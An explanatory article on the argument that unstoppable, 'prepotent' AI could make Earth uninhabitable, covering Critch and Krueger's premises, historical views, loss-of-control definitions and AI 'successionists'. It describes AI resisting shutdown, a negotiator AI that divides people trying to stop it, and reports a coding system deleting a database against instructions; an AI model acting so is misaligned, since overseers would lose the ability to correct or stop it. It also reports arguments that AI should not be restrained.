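# The risk that AI systems become unstoppable and make the Earth uninhabitable for humans

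## The concern in outline and where it came from

The argument that unstoppable artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction has two steps. First, AI, meaning machines that do work that otherwise takes human thought, could become so capable that no group of people could halt it. Second, its continued activity, such as mining, construction and power generation, could change the Earth until humans can no longer live there. People who hold this view place the danger at the first step because, although the planet might stay habitable for some time afterward, humans would no longer have a say in whether it did.

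The most explicit version comes from two machine-learning researchers, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They wrote for colleagues who already took the possibility seriously, and they expressly declined to argue that extinction is likely. Broken into steps, the argument has five premises:

1. People can build AI systems able to transform the Earth.
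2. People could lose the ability to stop those systems.
3. The systems' activity would change the planet on a large scale.
4. Most large changes to the planet are fatal to humans.
5. Nothing ensures that the change stays within limits humans can survive.

If all five hold, humans would probably die out once such systems were running and nobody could stop them. Someone can accept all five and still think that nobody will ever build such systems, or that people will have the sense not to switch them on.

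### What each premise asserts

The first premise is about what is physically possible, and it includes no date. "Transform" here means change on the scale of farming or the industrial revolution. Critch and Krueger support the premise by arguing that humans are a product of random evolution and natural selection. They see no reason why such a process should have produced the greatest possible control over physical surroundings.

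The second premise is about people acting together, so it is not met if one company loses track of a program but a government can still shut it down. The premise also doesn't specify how people would lose the ability to stop a system. The system might defend itself or act too fast for anyone to respond. People might also come to depend on it so heavily that they cannot bring themselves to turn it off.

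The third premise rules out an unstoppable system that leaves air, sea and land as they are, such as one that only proves theorems on existing computers. Critch and Krueger include large-scale change in their definition of the systems that worry them, so for them the open question is whether anyone will build such a system. Other writers predict the change, arguing that almost any large undertaking uses up materials and energy.

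The fourth premise is that humans can survive in a narrower range of physical conditions than machines can. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, low radiation, and air pressure and temperature within a narrow range. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Critch and Krueger concede that any particular route to an unlivable Earth is improbable, but they argue that there are very many routes and only one has to occur.

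The fifth premise is that humans would not survive by default. Critch and Krueger grant that builders who kept extinction in mind and coordinated with great care might keep the changes within survivable limits permanently, but they leave open how much care would be enough. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because if someone could reliably identify the survivable changes in advance, it would hardly matter that most of the others are deadly.

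In the five-premise argument, the deaths are a by-product of something else the machines are doing. None of the premises mentions hatred of humans, consciousness or a single machine in charge, and they leave out scenarios in which people use AI to kill other people. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press survey of doomsday scenarios in the Los Angeles Times, covers nuclear war and engineered diseases alongside runaway AI. It notes that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, still pictured humans overseeing and carrying out an attack with a novel pathogen.

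Experts who reject the conclusion dispute different premises. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published expert statements into three camps, but notes that many people hedge between them. Proponents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of AI far more capable than any person and, most commonly, to die out as a result, though the label also covers permanent subjugation. Proponents of the dominance doctrine expect equally powerful AI but assume that its operators will keep control of it and use it to overpower their rivals, so they deny the second premise. Proponents of the replacement doctrine expect machines to take over much human work without overturning civilization, so they in effect doubt the first. Both the extinction and dominance camps think that a superintelligent machine could outmanoeuvre any human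 effort to contain it. They disagree about whether engineers will find a dependable method of control before such a machine exists.

### The vocabulary

A machine's goal is an outcome that its behaviour keeps tending toward even as circumstances change. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require wishes or feelings, so even a thermostat has one. An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions toward a goal, checks the results and adjusts.

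The argument does not strictly depend on agents. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether the units cooperate or compete and whoever made them. So ten thousand programs belonging to rival firms can count as one system, and together they could do damage that none of them would do alone.

Developers give a modern AI system its behaviour through training rather than by writing it out line by line. They start with a large network of adjustable numbers, give it examples or tasks, score its output, and let an algorithm repeatedly shift the numbers toward better scores. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of control and communication in machines and animals, described checkers programs that learned by an early relative of this method. Between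 games, such a program reviewed the record and worked out which weights for things like the value and mobility of pieces would have matched the games that ended in a win. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines were already not completely under their makers' control. The makers had defined winning but had not chosen how the program would try to win, and could not easily foresee it.

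Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system tends toward and what people want from it. The usual illustration is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paper clip factories. Any real system will be misaligned to some degree, since people want many things and disagree about them. Critch and Krueger therefore set a low and definite threshold, counting an unstoppable AI as misaligned if humanity cannot survive it.

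Bostrom also supplied the standard definition of superintelligence in 1998: an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Amadori and colleagues report that some adherents of the extinction doctrine believe such a machine, once built, would quickly surpass humanity's combined intelligence too. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, sets a lower bar and covers systems that can do most of the tasks humans do. News reports often conflate the two.

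An existential risk, broadly defined, is a threat of human extinction or of some equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Critch and Krueger consider only extinction, because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad.

### From Turing to the present

The fear that machines might take control is older than the computer. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler wrote about it in *Erewhon*, and Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, referred to Butler when he discussed it in 1951. Turing was giving his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. In the passage that Critch and Krueger reprint, he supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and considered the consequences of building them. He thought they would soon surpass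 human abilities, would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and he concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

Turing was less definite in a second talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. In the passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that the species should feel greatly humbled even so. In the same year, then, he considered both that people might be able to switch the machines off and that the machines might take over. He put forward the second premise, loss of control, without a mechanism, and did not suggest in either passage that the planet might become unlivable.

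Nine years later, Wiener argued that a machine's speed could keep people from stopping it in time. It may process data faster than people can follow and do damage before anyone understands what it is doing, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about the position of the limbs, so the patient falls over. Similarly, a working off switch is useless if nobody learns in time that they should press it.

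Wiener connected this to a worry about the purposes people give machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A learning machine that had practised on war games might learn a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. If people start "a mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere", he wrote, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. This is close to the fifth premise. If nobody can correct a mistake later, the purpose has to be right at the start, and Wiener thought people were not good at getting it right.

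I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, then proposed how machines might become so capable, in a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, notes that others have called it the technological singularity.

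Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him sometimes drop this condition, under which humans would rely on the machine itself for the means of controlling it. Wiener had doubted this kind of docility, writing, based on the history of slavery, that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

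Until then, the literature was mostly about who would be in charge. The American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the physical side of the argument in his 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He argued that an AI could destroy people without any ill will toward them, because human bodies are made of atoms it could use for something else. Critch and Krueger list the chapter among earlier statements of their own claim that the Earth is likely to become unlivable by some route, even if no single route is likely.

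In 2014, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave a more systematic argument that humans could lose control of AI. He argued that machines with very different final goals would share certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because those help with almost any goal. This claim is called instrumental convergence. If it is right, a superintelligent system would tend to resist being switched off, whatever its makers had wanted from it.

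Critch and Krueger thought that Bostrom's argument proved too little about too narrow a class of machines. They observed that his reasoning seems to assume something close to a rational agent pursuing a goal, and that his definition of superintelligence lists more abilities than a machine would need to be dangerous. They looked for the smallest sets of abilities that might make a machine dangerous, and called AI "prepotent" if people could not stop its transformation of the Earth. They also wrote, in 2020, that the AI systems then in use were too limited to pose a risk on this scale.

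Within three years the subject had moved well beyond specialists. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Amadori and colleagues, its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI systems.

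Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares took the strongest position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of its companion pages, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, addresses the hope that a machine might come out of training with at least some humane values. It describes a hypothetical superintelligence that shares every human desire except the taste for novelty, and so steers toward a future in which the same "best" day repeats forever. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect this to happen, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right would almost surely keep the machine from acting before they had finished. They use the example to show that a near miss can still be a catastrophe once a system can get exactly what it aims at and exclude humans from the decision. But people might well be alive in that future, so the claim that AI could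 make the Earth uninhabitable for them needs a further argument.

Headlines in August and early September 2026 about AI systems breaking into outside computers, and calls from several AI executives to slow development, turned the concern into a public dispute. On 8 September the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, stating that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Klare 2026, *How AI Could Kill Us All*). He has also admitted that he finds it very difficult to convey specific scenarios. In the Los Angeles Times, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismissed the doomsday arguments as science fiction, saying they "just don't really hold water" and help the AI companies recruit.

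## Prepotent AI: what counts as unstoppable and unsurvivable

Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would change humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has changed it so far, and humans would be unable to stop or reverse the change. In ordinary English the word means very powerful or predominant. Its equivalents in several languages descended from Latin also mean arrogant or despotic, but Critch and Krueger did not intend that meaning.

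### The two conditions

To meet the condition about scale, an AI system must change the planet at least as much as people have so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Ruining a country's banks, or even killing a million people, would not be enough. The change doesn't have to be harmful, or intended by anyone. Critch said in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, that he liked judging AI by its impact rather than by what it is trying to do.

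A prepotent AI system is unstoppable in the sense that no group of humans living at the same time could stop or reverse the change it causes, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should. This excludes changes that continue only because people disagree. For example, an industry that keeps polluting because governments can't settle who should pay for the clean-up isn't unstoppable in this sense, because people could stop the pollution if they agreed.

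Machines are not prepotent if people can either stop or reverse the machines' changes to the Earth. Being able to switch the machines off is therefore enough, even if the forests they cut down never grow back.

Critch and Krueger add that altering the change does not count as stopping it. Suppose machines are covering the continents with solar farms, and people get them to build on the oceans instead. The machines are still remaking the planet, so people haven't stopped them. If people got them to move to the Moon, the machines would no longer be remaking the Earth, and it would be fair to say that people had stopped them. Critch and Krueger give no rule for how much redirection is enough to count as stopping.

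Whether an AI system is prepotent also depends on the humans who face it. A better-equipped generation might be able to manage a system that another generation could not stop.

### Three classes and three moments

The two conditions define nested classes of AI systems. The broadest class is transformative AI, which changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. Prepotent AI is transformative AI that humans cannot stop. Unsurvivable AI is prepotent AI whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. Critch and Krueger mostly call it misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI, and treat the two names as equivalent.

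Critch gave the Future of Life Institute an example of a system that is transformative but not unstoppable. A robot sells solar panels door to door so cheaply that nearly every roof gets them, countries stop needing each other's fuel, and world politics changes as a result. People could stop this process by not answering the door.

Definitions of the widest class, transformative AI, vary. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines it by its potential to lead to "practically irreversible change", either across society or, at a narrower level, in a single field. The paper compares the narrower level to the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare. Irreversible change is not necessarily unstoppable, since people can stop building nuclear weapons even though they can't erase the knowledge of how to build them.

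For each class, Critch and Krueger define a deployment event as the moment when someone puts a system of that class to use or when a system already in use becomes one. A deployment event can therefore happen without anything that looks like a launch. In one of their examples, a group runs a powerful AI system for managing machine-learning work online, but the system lacks some key ability. Around the same time, a second group publishes an algorithm. The system acquires the algorithm, gains the ability and becomes prepotent, though neither group alone built a prepotent system.

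A system can become unstoppable or unsurvivable without changing if humans become weaker. For example, if a war destroys much of humanity's capacity to look after itself, people may no longer be able to survive a system whose effects they could have survived before.

People's options depend on which moments have passed. After the transformative moment, they face an enormous change but may be able to stop or undo it. After the prepotent moment, they can do neither, although they might be able to steer the change, for instance toward uninhabited places. After the unsurvivable moment, they cannot prevent extinction, but they might go on living for a long time. In an example Critch gave for the Future of Life Institute, a technology becomes unsurvivable in 2085, and humans are doomed from that year on, even if the technology takes much longer to kill them.

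The moments have to come in this order. They can be years apart, but they coincide if someone switches on a machine that is already unsurvivable. People may also fail to notice them. Someone who can still steer a prepotent system might easily believe they are in charge of it. Developers who don't realise their system is prepotent, or will become so, will have designed their safety measures for a weaker one. Critch and Krueger therefore think such a system is relatively likely to turn out unsurvivable.

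Humanity could also die out while the Earth remained habitable. Critch and Krueger use the word "extinctive" for a wider class of systems, which includes those that lead to extinction even though people could have saved themselves at every point along the way. Machines would be extinctive but not unsurvivable if, for example, they provided such good company that people gradually stopped having children, even though the air was fine, food was plentiful, and the last generation was still able to have children.

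Ordinary neglect is different, because if people put off stopping a harmful system for too long, they eventually can't save themselves, and from then on the system is unsurvivable. Critch and Krueger place extinctive systems between prepotent and unsurvivable ones. This is a little odd, because the people in the story might also be able to switch their companions off, in which case the companions would not be prepotent. Critch and Krueger don't pursue the category because they suspect that most prepotent systems would also be unsurvivable.

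### Hard cases

The internet is not prepotent, because it relies on people to supply its power and repair its equipment, and humanity could turn it off if everyone agreed to. Critch allows that one might call it transformative, and Critch and Krueger mention it as a machine with no owner, which makes it hard to shut down by legitimate means. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that humanity could probably also give up electricity if everyone decided to, though with great difficulty. In both cases the obstacle is that no person or body has the authority to order a shutdown, and the definition of prepotence does not consider authority.

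The fossil-fuel economy is not an AI system, but it has changed the planet on the required scale, and several decades of effort have not stopped it. Critch still counts climate change as stoppable, because people would succeed if every human agreed to stop causing it. He is right about emissions. The carbon dioxide already in the air would keep the planet warmer for centuries, but under the definition a change is stoppable if people can either stop it or reverse it.

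An invasive species that has settled a whole continent can be unstoppable without being prepotent. Fences, traps and poison may reduce its numbers without ever eliminating it, and under the definition this alters the change but doesn't stop it. The species can be unstoppable just by eating and breeding, without planning or outwitting anyone. It isn't prepotent because the change it causes is too small and because it isn't a machine.

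Critch's hard case is a benevolent system that nobody can switch off. It builds infrastructure worldwide to look after people's health and education, perhaps forever. He classes it as prepotent but not unsurvivable. His interviewer, Lucas Perry, suggested that no unstoppable system could really be good for humans. Critch thought this possible, because people who reflected long enough on the value of human autonomy might conclude that a system they can't stop would alienate and eventually destroy them. Even if it would not, he considers the benevolent system dangerous to aim for, because people who aimed for it and missed would die.

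The definition is least clear when people can stop a system only by causing enormous harm. Suppose AI systems run the farms, the power grids and the water supply, nobody remembers how to do the work by hand, and switching the systems off would kill several billion people. Under a literal reading, these systems aren't prepotent, because people can stop them. Yet Critch told the Future of Life Institute that dependence is a major way AI could become prepotent, because a society can become so intertwined with a technology that stopping it is very hard.

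The literal reading has a worse problem if switching the systems off would kill everyone and leaving them on would slowly make the Earth unlivable. Humans would die either way, so the systems would be unsurvivable, but they would still be stoppable in the literal sense. Critch and Krueger hold that every unsurvivable system is prepotent, which is true only if "able to stop" means something like "able to stop and survive".

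### Superintelligence and uncontrollable AI

Bostrom defines superintelligence by what a machine can do intellectually, while prepotence depends on what happens to the planet and whether people can prevent it. Critch and Krueger think a machine could be unstoppable without being superintelligent, through a narrower set of abilities such as copying itself faster than people can respond. It is less clear whether a machine could be superintelligent without being prepotent. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post prompted by the interview with Critch, raises the question of whether that idea is even meaningful. It seems at least coherent, since a superintelligence would not be prepotent if it ran on a single computer, connected to nothing, whose owners were ready to unplug it at any moment. Bostrom argued that it would be unlikely to stay that way.

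"Uncontrollable AI" usually means a system that can evade or defeat nearly every human attempt to correct its decisions or limit its influence. The phrase suggests that the system has a plan and people try to block it. A system can be prepotent without any such contest, because people might never try to stop it or might have made themselves unable to. An uncontrollable system also doesn't have to be prepotent, since it could defeat every attempt to remove it and still leave the planet much as it was.

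### Loss of control

Laws and official reports use the phrase "loss of control", but it has no settled meaning. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date". The paper points out that a chatbot that gets around one of its restrictions technically counts as loss of control.

Some definitions set a similarly low bar. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, even if a government might still be able to shut it down. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues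 observe in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that this has arguably happened already. They cite a coding system that deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything.

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets a higher threshold. Its 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noted that this left open whether people had lost control if they could still regain it at enormous expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes such cases, defining loss of control to cover scenarios in which regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". A system could become prepotent through either of the two kinds of loss of control that the report distinguishes: active, where AI systems undermine human oversight, and passive,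 where people rely on AI so heavily that their control wears away. The report concentrates on the active kind.

Neither the EU wording nor the Safety Report's mentions any change to the planet, so a system can be out of control without being prepotent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the 2026 wording for emergency planning, adds that even a permanent loss of control might leave humanity completely marginalised rather than extinct. Critch and Krueger likewise allow that humanity could survive a prepotent AI.

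The definitions sort the same imaginary cases differently:

| Case | Prepotent? | Out of control under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*? | Out of control under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding system deletes a company's database against instructions | No | No | Arguably |
| A general-purpose system spreads across the internet and nobody can remove it, but it changes little else | No | Yes | Yes |
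| General-purpose systems that nobody directs any longer have remade world farming, and switching them off would cause a global famine | Not if "able to stop" is literal | Yes | Yes |
| A general-purpose system that nobody can direct or stop remakes the Earth to suit humans | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy report, contains the closest definition to prepotence among those that Stix and colleagues collected. It describes a future system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Like Critch and Krueger's definition, this one concerns the system's impact and what all humans together could do about it.

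Stix and colleagues prefer to treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They graded each scenario by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). "Deviations" do less than about $1.4 billion of damage. "Bounded" loss of control is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Their example is human extinction, so this category comes close to unsurvivable AI.

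Their chart can't represent the rest of the prepotent class, however. They used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so the two always rise together, and a permanent but mild change can't be plotted. They also considered only harmful outcomes, which excludes the benevolent system.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the people instead of the machine, and defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Control comes in levels and always belongs to somebody, so one group can have it while another has lost it. On this account, humans can lose control without any machine gaining it, if AI disrupts something they depend on. They might also keep control of what they care about without controlling the AI. People living under Critch's benevolent system could control their meals, friendships and careers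 but have no control over what happens to the planet. This account describes human life under such a system more fully than the word "prepotent" does, but it doesn't identify the point after which people can no longer correct a mistake, which is the point that matters for extinction.

### Problems with the definition

Critch and Krueger acknowledge that they call a system unsurvivable if it would "bring about" deadly conditions, but don't define that phrase. One system might build a second system that makes the Earth unlivable. If the first system brought this about, then a great many harmless-looking programs might count as unsurvivable because of something that happens several steps later. If it did not, a developer could truthfully call a system survivable even though its products will kill everyone. Critch and Krueger conclude that the phrase must be defined before anyone can make a scientific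 claim that a system will not bring about such conditions.

The definition also treats stopping a system as something people either can or cannot do, when in practice it takes time and money. If a united humanity needed ten years to shut down a network of automated factories, and the air would become unbreathable in five, people could stop the factories but not in time to save themselves. A claim that people can stop a system is therefore useful only if it includes a deadline and a cost. The 2026 Safety Report addresses cost by counting "extremely costly" cases, but this requires a judgment about what is extreme.

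One objection to the unanimity condition is that real societies never meet it, so a system might count as stoppable for decades while nobody stops it. Using "not prepotent" to mean "safe" would therefore be a serious mistake. The condition is still useful because it separates problems that people could solve by cooperating from those they could not solve even if they cooperated, and the two need different remedies.

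Critch doesn't apply the condition very strictly. One of the systems he described to the Future of Life Institute is a brilliant negotiator. Everyone wants it to stop, but whenever people try to organise, it divides them again with threats and offers, and he counts it as prepotent. If a failure to stay organised is enough, it is harder to explain why climate change isn't unstoppable too. The best answer is probably that the negotiator itself breaks up the agreement, so its ability to do so is part of its power, whereas people disagree about the climate without a machine dividing them. Critch and Krueger don't state this explicitly.

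"Prepotent" and "misaligned" are also defined by outcomes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) objects that the term "transformative AI" names the result he is trying to forecast rather than its cause. The objection applies more strongly to "prepotent". A prepotent system is unstoppable by definition, but that definition doesn't help a developer determine whether a system in the laboratory is prepotent. Critch and Krueger accept that recognising prepotence in advance would require a rigorous scientific theory that allows for systems hiding what they can do.

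If misalignment is defined by extinction, a system that kept humanity alive forever in misery would not count as misaligned. Perry pointed out that some futures are worse than extinction, and Critch replied that this was why he thought "unsurvivable" was the better word. He and Krueger had used "misaligned" because some readers of drafts preferred it. Critch said that drawing the line at extinction was a value judgment and that he disliked leaving it implicit in the paper. He still thought the line was reasonable, partly because much of the work that would prevent extinction would also help prevent other disasters.

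In the paper, both men suggested only that building prepotent AI seemed an unnecessary risk, but they have since drawn firmer conclusions. In the interview, later in 2020, Critch said people should never build it. He argued that humans don't manage the planet perfectly, but as long as they keep control, they can notice when things start to go wrong and gradually put them right.

In a short statement from January 2026, Krueger (2026) predicted that AI systems would surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless something changed. He thought humanity could then lose all its power and die out, either quickly through a "rogue AI" or gradually, and that this could be more likely than not. He called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems and said other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

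## Losing control compared with creating a successor

Two different fears lie behind many warnings about AI and human extinction. One is that people will lose control of AI systems and be unable to stop or redirect them. The other is that people will create a successor, an artificial form of intelligence that replaces humanity as the leading actor on Earth. People often discuss losing control and creating a successor as if they were one event, but the five-premise argument relies on the first and doesn't include the second.

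### Four cases

Either fear can come true without the other, so there are four possible combinations:

| | No successor | A successor |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control | AI systems remain tools that people can switch off | AI systems do most of the governing and inventing, but people can overrule or dismiss them |
| People lose control | Machines copy themselves across the Earth without any plan | AI systems run the planet and nobody can remove them |

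AI systems that remain tools can still do terrible harm. The technology investor Elad Gil gives sabotaged power grids, manipulated elections and an engineered virus as examples. He thinks humanity could survive all of these, because in the worst case people could shut down every data centre and start again. He is probably too optimistic about the virus, which would keep spreading after the computers were shut down.

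In *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in Silicon Valley, describes something close to a successor under human control. In one of his proposals, each citizen trains an AI on their political preferences by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire or naming a favourite pundit. The AIs then negotiate for thousands of hours, and each votes as its citizen would if they were cleverer and better informed. Citizens can always override their AI and vote directly. If these AIs also did most of the world's science and industry, they would in practice be the leading actors on Earth, but people could still stop them.

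If a successor must by definition have final authority, then nobody could keep control of one. This follows from the definition alone, so it isn't a separate reason to fear succession.

A machine could also end humanity without becoming its successor. Suppose someone builds solar-powered mining machines with a fixed program to dig up ore, refine it and assemble another machine. If their number doubled every month and nothing ran short, one machine would become about a trillion in 40 months. They might strip the land and foul the air until people could no longer live, then run out of ore and stop, leaving nothing in humanity's place. Nobody has built such machines, and the example isn't a forecast. It shows only that a thing can be deadly and impossible to stop without having a mind, a culture or any interest in ruling.

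The economist Robin Hanson would still call the mining machines descendants of humanity. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he uses the word for anything that an earlier thing causes and that shares some of its tendencies. This definition includes even a row of pebbles that somebody has kicked. He expects a self-copying computer virus to be a short-lived line of descent, with better prospects if it can alter its copies. Even a short-lived line can do a lot of damage. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from their makers and do the least harm to other descendants. The mining machines would inherit almost nothing from humanity and would kill all its other descendants.

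In the remaining, more familiar case, AI systems run the planet and nobody can remove them. People might die out or live on as dependants. Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligence will make humans "like pet Labradors", according to an Axios report quoted in *Being Against Handoverism*. This case also includes Critch's benevolent system that nobody can switch off.

Whether people can respond when something goes wrong depends on whether they have kept control, not on whether they have created a successor. This is the main reason for treating control, rather than succession, as what matters for survival. Building a successor is still a risk, since it may be the most likely way to lose control.

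### People who welcome a successor

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes a subculture of "AI successionists", who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution. Because they think AI systems could become morally better than people, they argue that it is wrong to restrain these systems or even to align them with human values. They would hand the world over to AI even if humans went extinct as a result.

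The idea goes back at least to the 1980s, when the roboticist Hans Moravec began calling future robots humanity's "mind children." In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) names Moravec and his fellow futurist Ray Kurzweil among those who spread the dream that technology could free the mind from the body.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award in 2025, also compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints part of a Wall Street Journal essay in which he asks whether parents would want a button that turns their child off for doing the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that humanity's understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio told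 Jacobin that people with such views were playing dice with humanity's future, and that he thought this should be a crime.

The comparison with children overlooks important differences. Parents can't switch a child off, but they have strong evidence about what kind of adult a human child becomes, and one badly raised child can't kill everybody. Sutton also claims both that a successor would be acceptable and that people shouldn't keep the power to stop it, but someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

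Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, comes closer to separating the two. In September 2025, he organised an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "worthy successor", which the Vox report describes as an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could be just a tool for people. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) writes that Faggella thinks people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once held a similar view but now rejects it.

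Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, sums up the successionist position as creating artificial life at all costs. That summary fits Faggella poorly, because his word "worthy" sets a condition. In an earlier essay, *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander wrote that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, were clearly separate individuals, and cared about things like art and philosophy. He pointed out that some curiosity comes with any goal, so even a machine whose only goal was to make paper clips would study physics to make more of them.

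A successionist with conditions like these has a strong reason to worry about losing control, because people can't reject a machine that turns out to be unworthy if they can't stop it. The mining machines would wipe out both humanity and its hoped-for heirs.

Other supporters see replacement as humanity's purpose. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humans an intermediary step and compares them to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main software. Musk used the same comparison in an October 2026 post, reproduced in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), where he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took this as approval of replacing humans. But Musk didn't say in the post what would happen to humans, and people could in principle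 send machines to other stars and go on living on Earth.

The word "successionism" may also be too narrow. Torres, in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), objects that it obscures another group, who want transformed versions of themselves to replace biological humanity. These people want an AI that obeys them and helps them merge with machines or upload their minds to computers. Torres attributes this outlook to most of Silicon Valley's dominant ideology, which is a sweeping claim about people who disagree on a great deal. But the distinction is useful because the biological species could disappear in such a future even if a person, or a digital copy of one, controlled the AI throughout.

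### AI as a rival species

Some critics think it is a mistake to create a rival species at all. Gil thinks AI is a tool in the short run but could become a form of life that competes with humans. He argues that this would require robots good enough to build factories that make more robots, and might also require AI that writes improved versions of itself. Without such robots, an AI that killed everyone would doom itself, because it would still need people to do its physical work. If AI did improve itself this way, the versions that copied themselves most and seized the most computing power and electricity would become the most common, whatever their makers had intended.

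Gil thinks giving AI a physical form would be extremely hard for humanity to reverse. Afterwards, people would have to bargain with machines over who got a lithium mine, or whether land should hold farms or data centres, whereas the owner of a tool never has to bargain with it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has likewise argued that natural selection would favour AI systems over humans, because competing companies and armies would keep choosing whichever systems gave them an edge.

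Hanson starts from the same theory of selection but takes a different attitude. He argues that living things have evolved to be wary of rivals who exist alongside them but indulgent toward their descendants, even very different ones. Since future AIs don't exist yet and will inherit much of human culture, he counts them as descendants. A reader replied that people rarely value descendants just for being descendants, and are attached to particular human beings and to humanity in general. The reply seems right about most people's motives. Hanson's argument also offers little reassurance to anyone alive when the machines arrive, because the machines will then be coexisting rivals as well as descendants.

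Thinking of AI systems as a species helps explain how people might lose control of them. If the systems vary, copy themselves and compete, training the first generation well may not be enough, because selection would keep changing later ones. But the harm would come from people losing control, not from AI being a separate species. Cattle are a separate species that reproduces and takes up an enormous amount of land, yet people decide how many there are. Gil is alarmed about his lithium mine because people would no longer have the final say over it.

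Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told TIME that people should think of AI as a new species and that losing control is the default outcome of building machines this capable (*The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*).

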